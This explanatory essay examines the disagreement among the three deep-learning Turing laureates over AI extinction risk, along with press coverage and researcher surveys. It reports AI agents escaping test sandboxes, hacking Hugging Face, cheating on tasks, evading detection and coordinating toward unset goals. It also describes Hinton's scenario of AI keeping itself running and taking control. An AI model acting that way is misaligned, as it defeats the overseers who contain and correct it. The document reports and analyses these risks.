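# What the Turing laureates' disagreement implies for deferring to experts on AI risk

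## What Hinton, Bengio and LeCun say about extinction risk

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, for their work on deep learning. In deep learning, engineers train a neural network, a large web of simple connected units, on examples until the connections produce the right outputs, instead of writing out the rules themselves. Nearly every prominent AI system of the 2020s uses this method, which is why the press calls the three men the "godfathers of AI". The nickname took hold after they won the award (Taylor 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). Since 2023 Hinton and Bengio have warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, an idea LeCun has called ridiculous.

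The laureates' disagreement matters most to people who cannot judge the technical arguments and have to decide whom to believe. Deference means adopting a view, or moving towards it, because someone better placed to judge holds it, without assessing the arguments oneself. Extinction risk means the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. Surveys often combine it with the risk of permanent and severe disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future.

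Commentators have drawn three conclusions from the split. Some say that because the experts disagree, nobody can cite expert opinion as settling the matter. Others say that two alarmed laureates out of three are evidence that the risk is serious. Still others say that skill in building AI does not make someone an authority on whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

### Hinton

*Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (2025) recounts that Hinton pioneered the neural network research behind modern AI at the University of Toronto and went to work for Google in 2013. In May 2023 he announced that he had left the company to speak freely about "the dangers of A.I." (Fortune, 2023). He has campaigned on the subject since, and won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024.

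His main worry has changed little. In 2023 he worried that AI would set itself objectives such as gaining power, as Taylor (2023) reported in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’* in the week of his announcement. He gave a fuller version in a September 2026 interview, which Ma (2026) summarized in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. He said that an AI system given a goal works out subgoals, the intermediate steps that help to reach it. If the goal were to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, a moderately intelligent system would conclude that the best way is to get rid of people. A very intelligent one would avoid that mistake because it would realize that people wanted less carbon dioxide for their own sake. But it might still act to keep itself running, because it cannot finish the task otherwise, and it might take control away from people because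 that is the quickest way to get things done.

Hinton's best-known estimate is 10–20%, but he has used it for more than one outcome. In 2025, according to Fortune, he gave it as the chance that AI systems "will take over", which would not necessarily kill everyone, and called it a "wild guess". In a session recorded in dig.watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he put the chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years at 20% and said such numbers are "all just gut feelings". By October 2026, he was giving 10–20% as the chance of human extinction over the coming decades, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's account of a Guardian interview (*辛顿回怼黄仁勋*, 2026).

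The estimate with the shortest time horizon came from Hinton's BBC interview on 9 September 2026. The presenter asked whether he believed there was a greater than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade. "A 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me," he replied, and added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible one. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026) includes both sentences, but its summary overstates his answer as a probability of *over* 10%. Hinton also told the BBC that an estimate of 1% would be silly, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026). He said he once expected the danger in 30 to 50 years, later in 10 to 20, and now perhaps in ten or fewer.

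Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, complained that Hinton's figure is based on neither science nor research. Hinton more or less conceded this. As 凤凰网 reported, he answered that he was not making a prediction and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. He said nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of overturning. So anyone who defers to Hinton on this is accepting his judgement that the danger is too large to ignore, and should not read much into the difference between 10% and 20%. He has also said that his private estimate, before he allows for his colleagues' opinions, is higher. In November 2026 he told Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that there was "a significant chance" of AI exterminating mankind, without giving a figure, and that people could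 still do a lot to prevent it.

### Bengio

In May 2023 Bengio, then scientific director of Mila, the Quebec AI institute he founded, published a blog post, *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, about autonomous systems that could do catastrophic harm to a large part of humanity. He reasoned that brains are biological machines, so a machine with human-level intelligence must be possible, and that computers' other technical advantages would then let them overtake people. He argued that such a system could be dangerous if its goals left out human well-being, even if nobody meant it to be. In July he told the Australian broadcaster ABC that he put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at around 20%. Like some of Hinton's figures, this includes catastrophes that fall short of extinction.

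Later that year Bengio and Hinton joined 22 other experts in proposing that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. VentureBeat reported the proposal and an opinion piece in which Bengio said the major risks were "keeping me up at night".

Bengio gave up the scientific directorship of Mila in 2025, though his profile still lists Mila and the university alongside LawZero, a nonprofit he launched to develop AI that is safe by design. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with a podcast, that LawZero's approach is to change the training objective so that the system becomes honest, and to get safety from that honesty (Wiblin, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*). In the same interview, he said that even a 1% chance of something going "really, really bad" was unacceptable to him. His case for action does not depend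 on the 20% figure, so lowering his estimate to 2% would not change his mind about what to do.

On 11 September 2026 Bengio published *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, about incidents that summer in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) had misbehaved. In the best-known case, in July, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bengio wrote that agents had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to evade detection, and "coordinated toward goals nobody had specified". He treats this as misalignment, meaning that AI systems behave in ways their makers did not intend. The Chinese journalist 董, in *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？*, reported two further points from the post. Bengio thinks that agents can already plan over days or weeks, and that the risk will get much worse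 if their long-term planning improves. He also suspects that companies' attempts to fix misalignment may only hide it, because they reward and select the systems that cheat without getting caught. On 24 November CBS News quoted him in the headline *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

### LeCun

At a press event in Paris in June 2023, LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta and a professor at New York University, called the idea of AI as a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous". By Taylor's account, he argued that fear of a takeover is "a projection of human nature on machines", that AI will run in a data center with an off switch, and that if a design turns out to be unsafe, "you just don't build it". He compared asking in 2023 how to make human-level AI safe to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody had invented the turbojet in 1930,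 and engineers later made it very reliable.

Fortune (2025) reported that by November 2025 LeCun was in talks to fund a start-up, and he has since left Meta. He is now executive chairman of that company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, and still holds his chair at New York University, according to the author note in LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*. AMI Labs works on "world models", systems that learn from video and spatial data how their surroundings behave and what their own actions would lead to.

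LeCun's view of extinction has not changed. On 1 October 2026 Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reported that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The headline is slightly off, because in the article "zero concerns" describes his reaction to the rogue-agent incidents. He considers those "totally preventable" and blames the companies. He said the agents should have been in sandboxes, isolated environments that keep a program away from outside systems, but "the sandboxes were leaky and horribly designed". Eleven days later, in Seoul, he called an AI takeover science fiction. According to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he argued that AI improves gradually and in many areas at once, so no system with superhuman powers will suddenly appear and rule over people. He also said that with proper safety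 standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet.

### Where they disagree

Hinton and LeCun describe the July incident in surprisingly similar terms when they discuss whether AI systems will form goals of their own. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," LeCun told Forlini. Hinton, in the interview that Ma summarized, said that present systems mainly try "to achieve whatever goal you give them". LeCun therefore sees the incident as an ordinary engineering failure, while Hinton sees this behavior as the problem itself, because agents given the narrow task of exploiting a software flaw worked out along the way how to cooperate and how to deceive the researchers. Bengio goes further than Hinton and writes of goals that nobody had specified. LeCun's diagnosis is probably right, since better sandboxes would have contained the agents, but it explains only how they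 got out. Hinton and Bengio are worried about why the agents tried to get out.

They also disagree about whether today's methods lead to human-level AI. Most current systems are large language models, neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text. LeCun predicted in 2023 that these would be a passing fad (Kahn, 2023, *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’*). By January 2026 he was warning that the industry was heading for what NYU's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry* (2026) calls a "dead end". He argues that language models cannot plan because they cannot predict the consequences of their actions (Podrocket, *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm*). That is hard to reconcile with Bengio's observation that agents now plan over days or weeks. In Seoul LeCun said that current AI mostly replays knowledge that people have already accumulated,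 but he made an exception for mathematics and software development. This is a big exception, because AI research consists largely of those two things. Kennedy reported that Hinton thinks AI is already close to developing its own successors without human help.

This second dispute is less about extinction than it seems. In June 2023 Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark publicly debated LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell on whether AI research poses an existential threat. The blog post *Munk AI debate*, whose writer sides with Bengio, summarizes each debater's views. Bengio and Tegmark thought that superhuman AI might arrive in 5 to 20 years and that language models were a reason to expect it. LeCun thought that human-level AI might arrive in the same period, but by a different route, such as his own research program. If he is right, the risk depends on what that other kind of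 AI would be like, and we can learn little about that from the shortcomings of language models.

The deepest disagreement seems to be over whether engineers can deal with safety problems as they come up. LeCun assumes they can when he compares AI to turbojets. Engineers improved jet engines by studying the ones that failed. Hinton replies that AI is a special case because people get no second chance if it goes wrong and takes over, as 凤凰网 reported.

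Part of this dispute is about wording. According to *Munk AI debate*, LeCun said at the 2023 debate that there was no existential risk because people would solve the problem, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to acknowledge the risk so that they would solve it. The post compares this to fire in a city, where an outside observer can say that fires rarely spread, but the head of the fire department has to think about it constantly. There is also a technical disagreement. LeCun believes he knows in outline how to build a human-level system that stays subservient, but the post argues that his design would produce one that pursues its own interests with no regard for people. Bengio has a design of his own, and Hinton thinks a solution may exist. None of the three regards safe AI as impossible, but LeCun expects it to come from normal engineering, while the other two think the present effort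 is nowhere near enough.

### What they agree on

All three accept that human-level AI is possible. LeCun said in 2023 that there was "no question" that machines would eventually outsmart people, though not for many years, and he has not retracted this. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he said in April 2026 that machines would need a new approach to reach human-like intelligence. He founded AMI Labs to pursue one.

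In 2023 they also largely agreed that the systems of the day were not an extinction threat. LeCun's turbojet comparison depends on human-level AI not existing yet, and the warnings from Hinton and Bengio, including the one-sentence statement on extinction that both signed that May, concerned future systems. LeCun still holds this view, and said in Seoul that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity. Hinton still thinks the danger will come from future beings that "may soon be smarter than us", but he now expects it much sooner. Bengio's position has shifted the most. According to 董, he wrote in his September post that today's systems already have the hacking skills and persuasiveness to act against human interests in seriously harmful ways. Serious harm is far short of extinction, so the three can still agree that present systems are not an extinction threat, but they no longer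 agree that these systems are little cause for worry.

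## How news reports and commentators have read the split

### Three news frames

Journalists have known since mid-2023 that two of the laureates are alarmed and one is not, but they have presented the split quite differently. In June 2023 Taylor, writing in Fortune, introduced LeCun under the subheading "A 'godfather of A.I.' begs to differ". The people he differed from were mostly in business. Taylor began with a poll of 119 chief executives at a Yale summit, 42% of whom thought AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years, then turned to Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, before Hinton and Bengio. This made LeCun look more isolated than he was, since 58% of the executives in the same poll said that AI could never destroy humanity and that they were "not worried".

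That October, The Peak's *The Godfathers of AI can't agree on how dangerous it is* presented the dispute as a quarrel between equals. LeCun had written a Facebook post asking experts who don't believe in AI extinction threats to speak up, and Bengio had argued with him about it online. The article mentioned Hinton only in passing, as another member of "Team AI Might Kill Us All", so a reader who missed the mention would have seen only one laureate on each side.

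In October 2026 Forlini called LeCun the only one of the three laureates who is "not deeply concerned" about the risks of AI, but the headline set him against Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. A day later Constantin (2026), *'I think he's completely deluded'*, used LeCun's verdict on Amodei as its headline, and a French report, *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*, described the whole debate on existential risk as a direct clash between the two men. Both run AI companies, which gives readers a reason to discount what they say about the industry. That reason applies much less to Hinton, who left Google, or to Bengio, who runs a nonprofit.

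### "No consensus"

In 2023 LeCun denied that the people who build AI were seriously divided. He called those who warn of severe and imminent danger "professional scaremongers", and said that people terrified of artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as a person at most tasks) are "rarely the people who actually build AI models". Both remarks appear in a script by jai, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum. The forum serves a movement concerned with how to do the most good, and many of its members consider AI a grave threat.

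Hinton and Bengio seem to count against LeCun's claim, since they built as much of modern AI as he did, although "rarely" allows for two exceptions. According to Andrew Ng's letter *Existential Risk?* (2023), the computer scientist Chris Manning made a similar claim, that the field has a large, quiet majority that builds useful software and does not share the fears of a loud minority. Surveys can test Manning's claim, but the views of three laureates cannot show what most of the field thinks.

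Others accept that experts disagree and draw no further conclusion. In October 2025 The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, asked five Australian researchers whether AI poses an existential risk. The introduction to *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) cites Hinton's 10–20% estimate and reports "no consensus", with three of the five answering no.

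Other outlets then republished the piece under their own headlines. Startup Daily's *We asked 5 experts if AI is an existential risk* (2025) summarized the result as "60% said no". The New Zealand site interest.co.nz ran it as *Two out of five experts say artificial intelligence will kill us all*, which is alarming and also wrong, because saying that AI poses a risk is different from saying that it will kill everyone. If one of the three experts who said no had said yes, the result would have been reversed. The panel included a professor of artificial intelligence, a specialist in computational intelligence and a lecturer in digital ethics, and it is hard to say which of them was best placed to answer.

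A commenter on the forum question *Is there an equally high level of expert consensus* agreed that there is no consensus, but the commenter's main point was that it is unclear who the relevant experts would be. AI researchers may be the best choice available, but their job is to make progress on particular problems, not to forecast the effects of everyone's progress.

### "Most of them are worried"

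The main evidence on the other side is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published in May 2023. It says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other society-wide risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it with hundreds of other researchers and industry leaders, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 70% of 1,001 US voters polled in July 2023 endorsed the same sentence, but only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did in 2024.

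The statement gives no probability of extinction, so someone who puts the chance at 1% could sign it as readily as someone who puts it at 50%. The signatures show that many experts want the risk taken seriously, but they are little evidence of how large those experts think it is.

jai drew a modest conclusion from Hinton's and Bengio's warnings in 2023. LeCun was misrepresenting the field, jai wrote, because both of his co-winners and the heads of the three leading AI companies shared the concern. People could still object to the idea that AI might endanger humanity, but they could no longer call it a fringe idea that real experts ignore. This is right, and it needs only two eminent people to be worried. It would hold just as well if they were outnumbered.

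Some of the press still treated catastrophic AI risk as a fringe idea. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price discusses a 2023 Nature editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and a Washington Post article a week later that traced the worry to "thought experiments at the fringes of tech culture".

Other writers have claimed much more than jai did. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) says there is "a broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat. Its evidence includes the 2023 statement, Bengio's 20% estimate and a survey in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Although 38% is a minority, the survey does not contradict the claim, because a 5% chance might also count as a significant threat. But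 the passage never mentions LeCun, and anyone who asserts a consensus should discuss its best-known dissenter.

### Disagreement as a sign of an immature field

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, try to turn the disagreement itself into a reason for worry. They set out the argument on the book's website, in *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*

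They say that roughly 100 out of 100 Manhattan Project scientists would have agreed that a global thermonuclear war carried a substantial risk of catastrophe, whereas the three deep-learning laureates split two to one. Experts in a mature technical field do not normally disagree this much about how a machine will behave, so the split suggests that the field is immature.

A field's immaturity is usually reassuring. Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without understanding in detail how it works, so when physicists were still arguing about the basic properties of matter, they were nowhere near building one. An outsider could have seen them arguing and correctly guessed that no bomb was coming soon.

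Yudkowsky and Soares think this inference fails for AI. Companies "grow" their systems by training them, and the systems become more capable every year although nobody understands how they work inside. They ask the reader to imagine physicists who could grow ever larger bombs in the same way. If two-thirds of the most decorated scientists then warned that the bombs might kill many distant civilians, and the other third called this ridiculous, nobody would find the disagreement comforting. They concede that disagreement does not prove their thesis, and claim only that it fits an immature field better than a mature one. They advise readers to evaluate the arguments.

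The comparison with the Manhattan Project is weaker than it looks. The figure of 100 out of 100 is a guess, and it concerns what would follow a nuclear war, whereas the laureates disagree about whether an AI catastrophe would happen at all. The comparison is also unfair to the dissenters, because their only argument in it is that people always predict doom, but LeCun has given reasons for his view.

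Another, more general reply is that experts would disagree just as much if the danger were merely speculative. Nobody can test a superhuman AI that does not exist yet, so people rely on analogies and temperament, and they disagree. To use LeCun's example, engineers in 1930 might well have disagreed about the safety of turbojets, and nobody could have learned from that whether turbojets were dangerous. Disagreement supports one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first, and here it seems about equally likely under both.

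The argument still supports a narrower conclusion, that disagreement should not reassure anyone about a technology that works before people understand it. The argument depends on the claim that AI is such a technology, which the rogue-agent incidents of summer 2026 support. That claim would be just as worrying if all three laureates agreed.

### Why these three?

The laureates are a convenient sample because their shared prize makes them look equally qualified. The Association for Computing Machinery, which awards it, did not choose them for their judgement about the future of AI or to represent the range of opinion in the field. The sample does have the advantage that, unlike the signatories of a statement about extinction, the laureates were not picked for their views on it. But three people is a very small sample. If only a quarter of all researchers were alarmed, a random draw of three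 would still include exactly two alarmed ones about one time in seven.

The count is also easy to change. Adding Ng, a prominent computer scientist whom Yudkowsky and Soares name beside LeCun as a dissenter, would make it two against two, though this simplifies his position. In his 2023 letter, Ng wrote that he struggled to see how AI could pose "any meaningful risk" of extinction, but also that he respected Hinton and Bengio, felt obliged to keep an open mind, and would talk to people who might explain the danger to him.

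Someone who wants to count only Turing laureates could add Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who won the 2024 award for reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results. Depending on their views, the five could split anywhere from four to one in favor of alarm to three to two against it, even though the risk itself would be the same.

The apparent expert view also depends on the date. One commenter on *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* recalled that five years earlier, one could have made a good case that nearly all experts agreed AI posed no existential risk. The split is probably not peculiar to the laureates, because Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found a similar divide among 111 AI experts, between those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent.

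### From laureates to laboratory staff

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI, and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. He said the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune. The National's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026) called his message the latest in a series of "increasingly dire warnings from within the industry".

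The story grew because Coxon's former colleagues agreed with him. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within hours that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Senator Bernie Sanders told his followers that "the very people building this technology" admit the danger, and promised a bill to pause AI development.

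Zeteo published *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) two days after the resignation, under a headline about nine AI experts warning that AI could kill us all "very soon". The experts were now people from the AI companies. Hinton, who had given his own 10% estimate on the BBC that same week, got one sentence in the introduction.

This coverage weakens LeCun's old claim that the people worried about AI are not the ones building the models, because Coxon had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from most of its data. LeCun's later criticism does not depend on that claim. He told Forlini that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", that effective altruism is "super toxic", and that its adherents inside the companies suffer from "paranoia". He now complains that the worried people have influenced one another, and if he is right, agreement among nine of them is much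 weaker evidence than nine independent opinions.

The staff are also a worse sample than the laureates in one respect, because they selected themselves by replying in agreement to a famous post, and colleagues who disagreed had less reason to speak up. Not all nine made the claim in the headline. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he did not know his probabilities on "literal extinction", though he found the pace of development terrifying. Commercial motives are harder to assess. The Associated Press noted that skeptics suspect companies of talking about the threat to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon denied that this was a "marketing stunt", and that motive seems unlikely for somebody who had just quit.

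### Studies of media and audiences

Researchers have analyzed how the press covers the dangers of AI, but apparently nobody has counted how often it presents the laureates as united, divided or two against one. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) categorizes the harms that news media around the world report, and groups extinction, loss of control and misalignment under existential risk. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) cites an analysis by Sanguinetti and Palomo, who found that coverage often depicts AI as autonomous, opaque and beyond human control.

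Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the largest experiment on how such coverage affects readers, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Across three studies, 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain saw five headlines about existential threats, five about present harms, five about benefits, or, in the control group, none. The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. On a ten-point scale, the effect was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Participants stayed more worried about present harms than about existential threats throughout. The study did not test how readers respond to experts who disagree.

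In 2024 the research group AI Impacts asked about 570 Americans how likely advanced AI was to cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, showed each of them an argument, and asked again. According to the group's report, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, the appeal to expert opinion did worst of all the arguments at raising estimates, below even a dummy argument about AI and music. A reader commenting on the results suggested that some participants may have lowered their estimates because they trusted the experts. The text gave 5% as an example of the experts' estimates, while the participants' own average was already 24%. The argument's poor showing may therefore not mean that participants refused to defer to experts.

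In the first round, AI Impacts had printed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people in that round, 21 lowered their estimates of the risk and 7 raised them. When the pollsters removed the counterarguments, estimates rose slightly on average. Seeing a dispute may therefore lower people's estimates, but the group calls its poll "small and scrappy", and people may respond differently to a dissenting laureate than to a printed counterargument.

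Live argument may persuade people more than a line about experts. Kestin and Soares surveyed people before and after a March 2026 event at Harvard, which consisted of a talk by Soares and a conversation in which Kestin raised objections. Among the 89 who answered both times, the median estimated probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. The respondents had chosen to attend a talk on the subject, and one of the two researchers was the speaker.

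Nobody seems to have tested how the laureates' split affects public opinion, which would require telling one group about Hinton and Bengio and another about all three laureates. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports that telling people that scientists agree made them perceive more agreement, which indirectly increased their support for AI research. Those messages concerned beneficial uses of AI, so the result may not apply to messages about extinction risk. Zhang (2026), in *Data for*, released the raw data from an experiment with 635 Chinese adults that varied whether information about AI risk came from scientists, AI companies, governments or other sources.

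## What surveys and forecasting panels show about the wider field

### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Superforecasters have a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-run questions, usually without specialist training in the subject. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years.

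The panel answered for two possible futures. If progress is slow, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. If it is rapid, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert's answers come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*:

| Progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
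| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These estimates include catastrophes short of extinction, such as an event that killed a billion people and left more than seven billion alive. They also include extinction, so anyone who answers consistently must give extinction a probability no higher than the one for catastrophe. But the definition leaves out a future in which AI takes control and few people die, which some of Hinton's figures include.

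The median expert's risk estimate, then, varies by a factor of five with the speed of progress. The gap between Hinton's and LeCun's estimates is much larger, so their disagreement about how soon human-level AI will arrive cannot explain most of it. The experts' written reasons suggest another possible explanation. Optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to impose protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The laureates have a similar dispute over whether people can fix safety problems as they come up.

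### What thousands of researchers said in 2023

The best-known survey of the wider field is older and much larger. In October 2023 AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 researchers replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. One group of 1,321 respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median estimate was 5%, and the mean was much higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high estimates.

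Other respondents answered slightly different versions of the question, and all respondents also estimated the chance of "extremely bad" outcomes, such as human extinction. Depending on the wording, 38% to 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%.

Hinton and Bengio are therefore more worried than the typical respondent, but many respondents share their level of concern. Many are also close to LeCun's view, with 42% putting the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%. In a random draw of three respondents, the probability that exactly two would put that chance at 10% or higher is between 27% and 39%. The laureates' split is therefore unremarkable, although "two out of three" overstates the share of respondents who were alarmed.

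Many respondents also combined views that seem incompatible in the laureates' public dispute. About 68% thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Seventy per cent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. Yet 55% of those who answered a question about other people's fears took a view similar to LeCun's, that concern about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research.

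The exact percentages deserve little trust. One version of the extinction question covered only disasters caused by people's inability to control AI. The median answer was 10%, twice the median for the broader question about AI advances causing extinction by any route, even though one route cannot be likelier than all of them together. Respondents also gave machines an even chance of doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but an even chance of doing the same for every *occupation* only by 2116. Grace and colleagues treat such gaps as evidence that the forecasts are unreliable. The answers still show that most respondents thought the risk too large to dismiss.

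AI Impacts has since published its 2024 survey as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. It calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which is puzzling because its own 2023 survey was larger.

Opinion may have moved further since. In 2023, 35% of respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% chose faster progress. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The questions differ, so the results only hint at a trend. A person can also want to slow down while thinking the risk of extinction is low, as Bengio's remark about a 1% chance shows.

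### Why only 3% named existential risk

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that seems to contradict these findings. In June and July 2024, the team, based at University College London, surveyed people who had posted AI papers on a preprint website, and it analyzed 4,260 responses. Respondents answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words, and the team sorted the answers into categories. Only 3.4% concerned existential risk, against 10.6% for malicious use, 9.9% for misuse, 8.8% for misinformation and 7.1% for jobs. O’Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly regard AI as a "normal" technology, and that a few powerful voices have distorted the public debate.

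The two surveys are compatible because a researcher can believe that AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening and which she might be able to do something about. AI Impacts found much the same order of concerns when it asked a similar question, about how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came top, with 86% of respondents saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

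The 3% figure also depends on how the team defined its categories. Worries about alignment and control made up another 4.0% of answers, and disempowerment 1.0%. Together the three categories account for at most 8.4%, about level with misinformation, and perhaps a little less because some answers fell into more than one category. Bengio's recent post about misaligned agents would fit the alignment category at least as well as the existential one. The UCL result is good evidence that extinction does not dominate researchers' worries, but the survey did not ask whether they dismiss the risk, so it does not show that 97% of them do.

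O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey on a different point, the prospects of today's methods, where LeCun seems to have been with the majority. Of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. In another survey they cite, of 2,352 AI scientists, the largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits, and fewer than 10% were skeptical of the technology. Those respondents do not appear to form two opposing camps.

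### The dispute over methods

Each team has criticized the other's survey. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treated researchers as if they had privileged access to the future. They argue that asking for the probability of a catastrophe hides researchers' uncertainty and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They add that an organization focused on existential risk ran the survey.

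Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, answered the general complaint in October 2025, in the group's *FAQ* on its methods. Grace accepts that the forecasts are rough, but argues that every policy on AI already rests on somebody's guess about the future. The survey also disproved the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. That finding holds even if the forecasts are inaccurate, as long as the researchers reported their views honestly.

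Grace's criticisms of the UCL survey are more technical. By her account it had a response rate of 4%, against 15% for her own, while O’Donovan and colleagues give theirs as 7.6%. The team sent 99,516 invitations, and the figure depends on who counts as having responded:

| Who counts | Number | Share of invitations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone who started the survey | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Everyone who completed it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
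| Everyone whose answers the team analyzed | 4,260 | 4.3% |

AI Impacts' 15% response rate is also somewhat generous, because it counts people who did not finish and leaves out the 1,607 email addresses that failed. About 95% of respondents finished the survey, or roughly 13% of all the addresses it was sent to. The fairest comparison is between completion rates, and AI Impacts' was about two and a half times UCL's, rather than the nearly four times that Grace's figures suggest. AI Impacts paid respondents $50 each, while UCL offered no payment.

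Grace also complains, correctly, that the UCL team excluded a fifth of the completed surveys (1,058 of 5,318). The team kept only people who had ticked "yes" on a consent form, so the exclusions probably had nothing to do with opinions about AI. The March 2026 paper explains that the team picked its invitees at random from 165,226 authors in four subject categories, so the complaint that the selection was not transparent no longer holds.

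Both surveys are open to non-response bias, which arises when people who answer a survey differ in opinion from those who ignore it. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents probably selected themselves to some extent. AI Impacts has done more to check for this bias. Its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have known that extinction would come up, and very few dropped out when it did. Grace's best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. These respondents are unlikely to have taken part because of a passion for AI safety.

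This makes it unlikely that committed worriers produced the result. It does less to rule out that researchers who find all speculation about advanced AI a waste of time never opened the survey. Grace thinks that few people stay away because of their opinions, but her evidence is thin, because only 12 people replied when AI Impacts asked those who had declined its 2024 survey to explain why. In the most extreme case, where every non-respondent would have answered below 10%, the share of the field at 10% or above would fall from 38–51% to 6–8%. There is no reason to expect the truth to be anywhere near that, but with a 15% response rate, the true share could still be considerably lower than 38–51%.

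Grace also concedes that some respondents probably had outcomes other than extinction in mind. A headline reporting a 5% chance of extinction therefore overstates what the survey found.

### Are unconcerned researchers less informed?

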